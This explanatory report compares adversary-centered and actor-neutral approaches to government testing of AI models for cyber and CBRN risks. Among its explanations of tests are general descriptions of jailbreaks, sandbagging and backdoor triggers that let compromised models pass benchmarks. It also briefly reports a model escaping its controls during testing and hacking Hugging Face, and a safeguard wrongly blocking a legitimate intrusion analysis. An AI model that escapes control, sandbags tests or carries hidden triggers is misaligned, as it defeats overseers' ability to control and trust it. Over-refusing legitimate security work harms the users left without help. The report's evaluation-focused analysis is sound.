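# Adversary-Centered and Actor-Neutral Framings of Government AI Testing for Weapons Risks

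## Who tests AI models for weapons risks, and what "framing" means

Advanced AI models can explain laboratory methods, write software and carry out multi-step tasks. The same abilities could help someone attack a computer network, or make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Since 2023, several governments have set up small technical teams to find out how much help models could give. The teams give a model questions and tasks, sometimes before its developer releases it, and record what it can do and what it refuses to do.

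Testers first have to decide which models to examine and which users to worry about. Adversary-centered testing focuses on the models of named rival states, what those states might gain, and the tester's lead over them. Actor-neutral testing focuses on what a model enables, regardless of who developed it or uses it. Since 2025, the US government has asked for a good deal of adversary-centered testing, with China as the main rival, while Britain and an international network of government institutes have mostly used the actor-neutral framing.

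### The three bodies

The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to a wiki page, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. On June 3, 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long passed under the guise of national security. The department gave the center six tasks:

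- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
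- look for security holes and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden behavior that a maker can trigger later);
- coordinate with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence community;
- represent American interests abroad on regulation and standards.

The center changed its name again in the autumn of 2026 because President Trump disliked the word "artificial", a complaint that Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces back to July 2025. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants, as Stanciuc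 (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. It keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term refers to the same technology. The current version of NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), dates from the day after the order. By October 12 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

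The center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the same six tasks in the same order as the 2025 statement. The differences are that "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces the name of one NIST laboratory. Most of the center's published evaluations carry the older name, CAISI, which is also the simpler label for the whole period since June 2025.

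CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. Its access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements, and a second executive order, signed in June 2026, did not change that. The order "encourages" developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA work on the secure release of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security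 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The center is also small, and its chain of command is unsettled. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. A month before that story, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

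The British institute grew out of a team that its chair began building in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had only one AI researcher at the time, the chair recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year the team, by then called the AI Safety Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers and an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on February 14, 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), linked the new name to a clearer, more focused remit.

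UK AISI also relies on developers agreeing to have their models tested. As of May 2024, the British government had not yet introduced any new AI legislation. The institute's access began with the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Since then, the government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. Beaumont wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

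The third body is a group of such institutes, with no parent ministry and no power over developers. UK AISI set out the plan in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul: the institutes would divide research and testing among themselves and make it easier for companies to deal with many countries at once. The members first met that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work includes a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, which NIST announced in the United States. All three bodies have now dropped "safety" from their names.

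### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it attempts a task. To use a harmless example, suppose governments were worried about sourdough bread. Testers would write 100 questions that a baker has to answer, such as why a loaf collapsed or how much water a flour needs, and mark the model's answers against a key. If the model can also take actions, they might give it control of an oven and see whether it can bake a loaf. The cheapest version is a fixed set of questions that a computer can run and mark. In early 2026 CAISI sought comments on draft guidance for this type, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices in the field as only beginning to emerge.

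Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards for a capability evaluation, because refusals would keep them from measuring what the model can do. They also have to watch for sandbagging, where a model does worse in a test than it could. UK AISI tested ways to detect this in 2025.

However high the score, a capability evaluation does not show whether a person with the model would do better than the same person without it. For that, testers need an uplift study. They might recruit 100 people who have never baked, and give all of them a kitchen, a day and an internet connection. Half of them also get the model. Judges who do not know which baker had which tools then taste the bread. If 20 of the 50 people with only the internet produce a decent loaf, and 30 of the 50 with the model do, the uplift is

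30/50 − 20/50 = 20 percentage points,

or, put as a ratio, one and a half times the success rate. If 30 people succeed in each group, the uplift is zero, even if the model answered every baking question correctly. Studies like this take time, money and willing participants, and the methods are still under discussion. Only in November 2026 did CAISI put out draft guidance for comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until February 22, 2027.

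A safeguard test measures how often a model refuses, or a filter around it blocks, requests that the developer has prohibited. Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot never to reveal a recipe. Testers ask for the recipe 200 times in plain words and count the refusals. Then they try disguising the request, for example by asking for a short play in which a baker reads the recipe aloud. A disguise that gets the chatbot to reveal the recipe is called a jailbreak. The chatbot might refuse 198 of the 200 plain requests but only 80 of 200 requests for the play, so a refusal rate means little unless the testers also describe how hard they tried to get around the safeguards. In April 2024, UK AISI found that even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards of the public models it tested. In 2025, working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, it still found new universal jailbreaks, which work across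 a wide range of requests.

Different kinds of test results are easy to confuse. A chatbot that readily gives out useless weapons instructions would do badly in a safeguard test but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A very capable model with strong safeguards would do well in the same test, but its risk depends on whether the safeguards hold. Users can also try to train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

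### Types of user

An uplift figure belongs to the sort of person on whom the testers measured it. Discussions of weapons risk usually turn on three sorts:

- A **novice** has no training in the relevant field, though perhaps a good general education and plenty of patience.
- An **expert** has advanced training and practical experience in the field, but not necessarily in weapons.
- A **state weapons program** is a government's own effort to develop weapons, with trained staff, laboratories and money.

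In the bakery example, these would be the first-time baker, the pastry chef and the bread factory. The model that raised the beginners' total from 20 loaves to 30 may not help the chefs at all, since 48 out of 50 of them would have succeeded without it. The factory can already make bread, so any gain there would probably be in speed, cost or volume, which a count of successful loaves would not measure. The AI Security Institute covered both kinds of gain in its 2024 report, which expressed concern about AI agents that let a malicious actor do things previously out of reach at a given speed, scale or level of competence.

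Testers cannot recruit a foreign weapons program for a study, so they have to use tests on novices, experts, and the model itself to infer what such a program would gain from the model.

Novices and experts can be of any nationality. Only the state weapons program belongs to a particular government by definition, so a tester mainly concerned with rival governments will tend to have such programs in mind, or at least the experts who might work for one.

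### Four questions that define a framing

A framing is a set of answers to four questions. The table gives the answers at each extreme.

| Question | Adversary-centered answer | Actor-neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose model do the testers examine? | A rival state's, chosen for that reason | Any model capable enough to matter |
| Whose misuse do they fear? | A rival government's, or that of people working for it | Anyone's who can get access |
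| What do they compare the result with? | The best models of their own country | What the same user could do without the model, or a fixed danger level |
| What do they use the result for? | Tracking a lead, or warning buyers off foreign systems | Repairing safeguards, or preparing for misuse from any quarter |

A framing can affect what a tester compares a model's score with, even if the test stays the same. In an invented example, a Chinese model answers 60 of 100 biology questions correctly, the best American model answers 75, and people with an internet connection answer 40. A tester who compares the Chinese model with the American one will accurately report that it is 15 points behind, and may convert the gap into a capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's. A tester who compares it with the people will report, just as accurately, that it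 is 20 points ahead.

Whose models get tested depends partly on access. CAISI and UK AISI need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and they have mostly worked with Western companies. They can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and in 2026 CAISI evaluated two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Real tests often mix the two framings. When CAISI examines how readily a DeepSeek model obeys a jailbreak, the choice of model is adversary-centered, but the person who types the jailbreak could be anyone. A government could also do the reverse and test an American model, with its developer's cooperation, to learn what a rival's weapons program could get out of it. CAISI's list of tasks is also mixed. The task on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons doesn't mention a country, while the next two are explicitly about adversaries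 and foreign systems.

UK AISI is close to neutral about whose misuse it fears, since its 2024 report refers simply to "a malicious actor". It uses the results for more national purposes. Beaumont presents the work as a way to keep the UK safe and describes exercises and briefings with national security partners. An institute can be neutral about who might misuse a model and still test on behalf of one country. UK AISI and CAISI, which has since been renamed twice, ran a joint pre-deployment test, and two governments that share one set of scores can still use them differently.

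The two framings are therefore the ends of a scale, and a test can fall at a different point on it for each of the four questions. The questions also differ in importance. Two tests may both examine a Chinese model, but their framings differ greatly if one test's results go to everyone who might download the model and the other's are used only to measure an American lead. Published evaluations usually make the choice of model and the comparison clear. Testers often leave the feared user and the intended use unstated, so outsiders have to infer them from the tasks chosen and the audience addressed.

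## The case for testing with adversaries in view

Two of the six tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025 name adversaries, and neither of them is the task that covers weapons.

| Task | Names adversaries? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidelines and voluntary standards | No | Security of AI systems in general |
| Evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks | No | Weapons |
| Comparison of American and adversary systems, adoption of foreign systems, state of competition | Yes | Trade and relative power |
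| Security holes, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Yes | Sabotage, spying and influence |
| Coordination with defense, energy and intelligence agencies | No | Support for the evaluations |
| American interests abroad | No, only "foreign governments" | Trade and regulation |

The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate its weapons work on "demonstrable risks" but did not specify whose models to test or whose misuse to worry about. CAISI could do that work in an entirely actor-neutral way.

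The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published seven weeks later, separates the two kinds of work. One instruction, which names no country, is for CAISI to test frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Its list of weapons adds radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. A separate instruction combines the two adversary tasks and focuses CAISI on critical infrastructure and the wider American economy. The plan's biosecurity section covers "malicious actors" of any kind who might order dangerous DNA. According to an encyclopedia article, *AI Action Plan*, the plan also assigns CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party messaging, which is a test of influence.

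The White House ties the plan's neutral instruction to adversaries in one sentence, arguing that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" before long. On this view, CAISI tests an American model partly to learn what a future Chinese model will be able to do, though an actor-neutral institute could run the same test.

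### The argument in five steps

Officials tend to assert parts of the case in passing. The fullest version comes from Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Remler previously led AI policy in a State Department office. In Congress, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026), Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on November 20, 2026. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

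1. A threat needs intent as well as capability.
2. Some hostile states have both.
3. A government answers to its own citizens, so it should look first at what hostile states could do to them.
4. A lead over those states buys time for defense, and testing shows what to defend against.
5. Depending on a rival's models creates risks of its own.

On this view, a government should therefore organize at least some of its testing around named states. The claims about intent, capability and lead time bear directly on weapons. A government's duty to its citizens applies to both weapons and trade. The argument about dependence mostly concerns trade, spying and influence, although sabotage links it closely to cyber weapons.

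### Intent and capability

France has enough nuclear missiles to destroy many American cities, but no American government plans its defenses around them, because France has no wish to fire them. Similarly, a high score on a hacking test matters more if the model's likely users want to attack the United States. Remler accepts that any capable model without safeguards poses some risks, but attributes the most significant ones to the political system that builds and uses the models.

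Intelligence agencies try to judge what governments intend, which no model test measures. The Commerce Department told CAISI to coordinate with those agencies, which suggests that they would identify hostile states and CAISI would measure what those states could do. A list of hostile states also helps a center as small as CAISI decide what to test first.

The difficulty comes with models that anyone can download. If millions of people have a model, some of them will probably want to do harm, and testers have reason to worry about them whatever their nationality. One of the House chairs' own examples involves a tool that an attacker from any country could use. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used a Chinese tool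 for probing network defenses, powered by a DeepSeek model.

A defender of the argument can answer that a state weapons program has far more resources to use alongside a model than an individual does. This is a good answer for biological weapons, which require laboratory work, but a weaker one for cyberattacks, because someone with a downloaded model and some rented computers already has much of what an attack requires.

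### Do hostile states have both?

To show intent, Remler relies mainly on Chinese law and policy. A 2017 law obliges all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion aims to make commercial advances available to the armed forces. Remler writes that practical friction slows this down but that no Chinese company can refuse the Communist Party. Procurement records show that the Chinese military is adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and that some units are starting to use them for intelligence tasks. On biological weapons, Remler cites the State Department, which has repeatedly raised concerns about Chinese research with possible military uses and says China has never verified that it dismantled its old weapons program.

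The evidence on capability is strongest for cyberattacks. According to the House chairs, an American developer reported in September 2026 on a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Without human help, the model could build complete exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

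The argument is harder to make for biology. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent against a human average of 22.6 percent. Remler concedes that this "alone may not matter" to a state with China's scientific talent. The users most able to turn a model's biological advice into a weapon may therefore need that advice least.

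Remler replies that such help could eventually make more dangerous experiments possible, and that careless research could be disastrous even without hostile intent. Chinese developers' technical papers don't mention testing for biological risks. In later releases, the refusal rate on one set of harmful biology questions fell from 96 to 7 percent for ByteDance's Doubao models and from 98 to 6 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. These are serious weaknesses, but they would probably help a lone extremist more than the Chinese government, which could get a model without safeguards whenever it wanted one.

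Observers also disagree somewhat about how hostile Beijing's intentions are. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. Remler regards Chinese safety rules as a tool of political control. Both accounts could be right, since a government can want hacking tools for its own army and still fear losing control of AI.

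Remler also expects hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea to benefit from Chinese open-weight models. To estimate what these hackers could do, testers need to know which capable models they can download. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones doesn't provide that information.

### A government's duty to its own citizens

Officials rarely defend the claim that a government should put its own citizens first, presumably because they take it for granted. The White House, for example, says that understanding new AI risks is vital for national defense and homeland security.

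But American models can also harm Americans. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, describes an OpenAI model that escaped its controls during testing and hacked the website Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, running on its own machines. The article proposes that every capable model, wherever it comes from, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. It argues that treating Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe would make safety "a smokescreen for protectionism".

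In a related criticism, Carvao (2025) and two co-authors called the institute's 2025 renaming a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasizes long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness above all. If they are right, a government could talk a lot about foreign threats while asking less of its own companies. In *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, Carvao had already noticed a tension in Lutnick's wording. Lutnick promised that national security standards would no longer limit innovators, and promised in the next sentence that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to those same standards.

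Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead saw the institute continuing its core mission under a new name, with attention to the risks of both domestic and foreign models. MacKenzie quotes his statement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Later events partly support both sides. CAISI continued to test American models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026, however, Carvao described the administration as having spent much of the past year dismantling its predecessor's safety arrangements and now rebuilding early model testing under national security pressure. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* presents this as a course correction. That describes the policy fairly but doesn't establish whether the new tests are any good.

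In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler answers the charge of protectionism by proposing one standard for all models, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". Remler doubts that any current Chinese model would come close to passing. Special attention to China would also correct an imbalance, since UK AISI's published work covered only American systems until 2026.

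The two sides in *Just Security* largely agree on how to design the tests but differ over what should follow. Remler suggests that the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting a Chinese developer's models because of the developer's ties to the security services. The precedent is a 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, which the department justified by citing Russian law and the software's access to users' systems, regardless of how well the product worked. A capability evaluation would be at most supporting evidence for such a ban.

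### How much time a lead buys

The White House's preview argument depends on a delay. American developers reach a dangerous capability first, CAISI measures it, and defenders prepare before a rival has a model that can do the same. The time to spare is

capability lag − time to test and report − time to build the defense.

Suppose testing takes one month and repairing the exposed software takes four. If the rival is seven months behind, the defenders finish two months before it catches up, but if it is five months behind, they finish on the day it does.

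These lags are realistic. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that the research group Epoch AI estimated Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Early in 2026, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie said the gap might be widening. But Zhipu's own model then took no more than five months to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. The House chairs now reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

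A rival can also shorten the lag by copying. The House chairs accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and train their own models on them, a practice called adversarial distillation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of part of their report, American security agencies have attributed industrial-scale campaigns to six leading developers. The accusation is weaker in some cases than in others. Moonshot, a Chinese startup, denies having distilled its Kimi K3 model, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the American model it supposedly copied came out too late to have made much difference.

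Some attackers can already use American models. Anthropic reported that a likely Chinese group had used Anthropic's system for an almost fully automated hacking campaign. An American model can therefore indicate what a future Chinese model will be able to do, and Chinese attackers can also use it directly. This is a good reason to test the safeguards of American models as well as their capabilities. A lead also gives no protection against misuse of the leading model itself. Remler points out that an American company can at least watch its users and cut them off, while nobody can cut off a model running on an attacker's own computers. It therefore still matters when downloadable models catch up.

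A lead also doesn't help a government that leaves its test results unused. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler, who was then at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The findings then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do. *Red Lines* recommends publishing an assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. That is ambitious, but in the summer of 2026 American and British testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days of its release.

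Although Remler wants more testing of Chinese models, *Red Lines* criticizes ranking them against American ones. It argues that rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A model that can run a hacking campaign alone is dangerous even if an American model could run a better one. This is a sound objection to measuring danger by how far Chinese models lag, but defenders can still use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare, and the absolute score to decide what to prepare for.

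The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because companies can often repair a software flaw within days or weeks of learning about it. A few months is much less useful against a biological weapon. The White House wants DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers more thoroughly and to share data on suspicious buyers, but those measures could take much longer to put in place than a software repair. They would also work against a malicious buyer of any nationality.

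### Dependence on a rival's models

Most of the House chairs' report concerns trade and influence. One of its five main findings covers the security risks of increasingly capable Chinese models. The other four cover how widely American companies use these models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers copied American capabilities, and Beijing's strategy of making other countries dependent on China.

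The chairs compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. AI models may be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

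Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. It also gives examples of companies using these models. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them for more than trivial uses. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had built its main model on a Chinese model from Moonshot, which became public only when an outside developer noticed.

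Dependence becomes a security problem if the maker can use the model against its users. In testimony to a congressional advisory commission, Lohn (2026) cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks, because the trigger may be a very specific input that no tester tries.

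Attention to a particular adversary improves a test most when testers are looking for triggers. They can't try every possible trigger, but if they know which country a model comes from, they can guess which subjects matter to that country's government. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. An actor-neutral test of coding skill could easily have missed this. The finding doesn't prove sabotage, because training data can produce associations that nobody intended. Remler raises this possibility about the political bias of Chinese models.

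Companies that use Chinese models can reasonably argue that open weights can run on American computers, so no data need go to China and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. Airbnb said that it used mostly American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. The comparison with Huawei equipment seems weak, at least for these companies.

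Remler replies that hosting a model locally doesn't remove its political slant or security weaknesses, and that code written for a startup may later end up with a defense contractor. The first point depends on test results, and the second on where the code goes. Neither shows that every use of a Chinese model is dangerous, and Remler doesn't claim that it is.

Most of the proposed remedies are procurement rules. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairs' 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. CAISI's findings had already been used to promote such rules in 2025, when Representative Darin LaHood hoped the center's newly published evaluation of DeepSeek would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government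 devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

Beijing can make the same argument about American AI. Lohn thinks Chinese leaders may fear relying on foreign AI that another country could cut off in a crisis or that its developers could secretly trigger. In the summer of 2026, Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*.

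## The case for testing without regard to who the user is

Beijing can make the same argument against Washington, so tests that start from a list of adversaries will cover different models in each capital, even if both governments worry about the same weapons. Britain has instead asked its institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave this instruction ten days after UK AISI took its present name, in a letter telling the chair of a House of Commons committee that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from" (Kyle, 2025).

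### How the institutes describe the risks

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced UK AISI's new name, lists the dangers the institute should study. People might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The list does not specify who those people might be. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) credited American companies with leading the way on security but wanted Britain to examine all models regardless of their jurisdiction.

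The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives several criteria for choosing which risks to study. They include whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it much worse, and whether a government research body is the right one to reduce it. The agenda places chemistry and biology under "dual-use science", meaning research that can do good or harm. It describes this risk in one line, as the misuse of AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, and withholds the details.

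The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, covers tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology and their ability to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and help when an experiment goes wrong. The institute is concerned that these abilities are available to everyone, including people who mean harm, and that AI is eroding some of the barriers that limited risky research to trained specialists. The report pools results from many models and doesn't name any model or company, so nobody can use it to rank countries.

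The international network began in much the same way. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members, nine countries and the European Commission, as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety. The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), issued a day earlier, suggests ranking areas of risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and how well society could withstand it. It also suggests deciding in advance how much risk to tolerate, so that a given test result would call for particular precautions. The joint statement doesn't mention any hostile state or group, though it leaves each member free to adapt the method.

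Since then the network has concentrated on measurement. When the network took its current name in December 2025, Beaumont argued that advanced AI is developed and used all over the world, so evaluation "has to be global too", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By February 2026 the members agreed that testers should state their purpose before they start. They had not settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the tested ability could lead to real harm, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

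In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide builds on draft guidance for automated tests from NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, so NIST has helped to shape the actor-neutral approach too. The guide leaves out uplift studies, safeguard tests and the interpretation of results. The network's members have so far agreed on automated tests, in which the user matters least because they need no human participants.

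The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes weapons risks by what AI enables. It puts biological and chemical risks under "malicious use", together with crime, manipulation and cyberattacks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. AI makes harmful work easier when it produces laboratory instructions, helps fix a failed procedure or answers technical questions, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. The summary adds that the real-world effect remains very uncertain because practical obstacles make such weapons hard to produce. These kinds of help could be useful to a government laboratory as well as a lone extremist.

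### Why the user's nationality might not matter

A model's abilities don't depend on the user's nationality. If a model can explain why a virus culture keeps dying, everyone who downloads it gets that same knowledge, whether they are in Leeds or Pyongyang.

Users can still get different results from the same model. Safeguards may work differently from one language to another, which is one reason the network's members want tests in several languages. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Testers can look for both effects by varying their prompts, without knowing who will use the model. A company that runs its own model can also turn away customers from certain countries, but this only changes who can reach the model.

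Testers also can't know who will use a model. UK AISI sometimes tests a model before its public release. After release, a company may not know who is behind an account, as the House chairs' complaint about fraudulent Chinese accounts illustrates. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see who uses it or how.

Even the victim of an attack may not know right away who carried it out, so a government that prepares for only one kind of attacker might prepare for the wrong one. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attacker had used AI tools, although the investigation was still going on (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

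Intelligence agencies may have a good idea of who is likely to attack, but testers don't have to build that knowledge into the test, because the agencies can combine it with any test score.

Where the attacker lived hardly matters to the victims of a contagious disease. An outbreak could reach London by plane whether it started in a hostile state's laboratory, an ally's laboratory or a cult's garage. Many of the defenses, such as vaccines, also work no matter who released the pathogen. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Cabinet Office promises greater resilience for Britain and the world.

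This part of the case is weaker for some other weapons. A nerve agent harms people near the place of release, so a government can reasonably worry most about attackers who want to reach its own territory. Malware, like a virus, can spread far beyond its target. According to several Western governments, Russia's military released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017, and it disabled computers at companies around the world.

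### The argument from spread

Who a company's customers are matters a great deal when that company is well guarded and has the only model that could help with a weapon, but it probably won't stay ahead for long. As algorithms and hardware improve, the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, so more developers can afford to build one, and some of them publish the weights. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy is cheap, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in that copy later.

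At the end of 2025, open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, according to outside data that the AI Security Institute cited. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and the same delay applies, anyone who can download and run an open model might gain it between May and September. A list of hostile states would then be little help in identifying who could misuse it.

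In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given as Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026) drew the political conclusion that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". Narayan also promised to use every power the government has, and did not present open models as a reason to give up on national defense.

The time defenders have to prepare for a capability is sometimes called an "adaptation buffer". It starts when they know about the capability, or expect it, and ends when malicious users can put it to practical use. UK AISI thinks that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can lengthen it. Like the American lead over China, the buffer gives defenders months to prepare, but it can shrink while the lead stays the same. If an American company published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the best American model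 would be just as far ahead of the best Chinese one, but the buffer would be gone.

The difference between the two framings shows in how the UK AI Security Institute labels its comparisons. In 2026 it measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It presents the result as a gap between open and closed models, even though the open models it highlights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese. A reader in Washington could take much the same figures as a measure of China's progress.

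Model weights spread faster than the laboratories, materials and experienced people that a weapon may also require. A head start of a few months can also matter a lot if a hostile government gets the model first, for example by stealing it. The user's identity matters less over time as weights spread, but it doesn't follow that it never matters.

### A fixed danger level

A tester who isn't measuring who is ahead can hold every model to the same standard. UK AISI, for example, compares models with people who have doctorates in biology or chemistry. The network's guide recommends methods that allow comparison across models, versions and dates. The scoring rules should stay the same, but testers may adapt their prompts to a model to find out the most it can do.

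An invented example shows what a fixed level adds. Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous once it scores 50 points on some test. This year the best American model scores 45 and the best Chinese model 30. Next year they score 75 and 60. The American lead is the same in both years:

45 − 30 = 75 − 60 = 15 points.

Someone who watched only the lead would see no change, although both models had passed the danger level.

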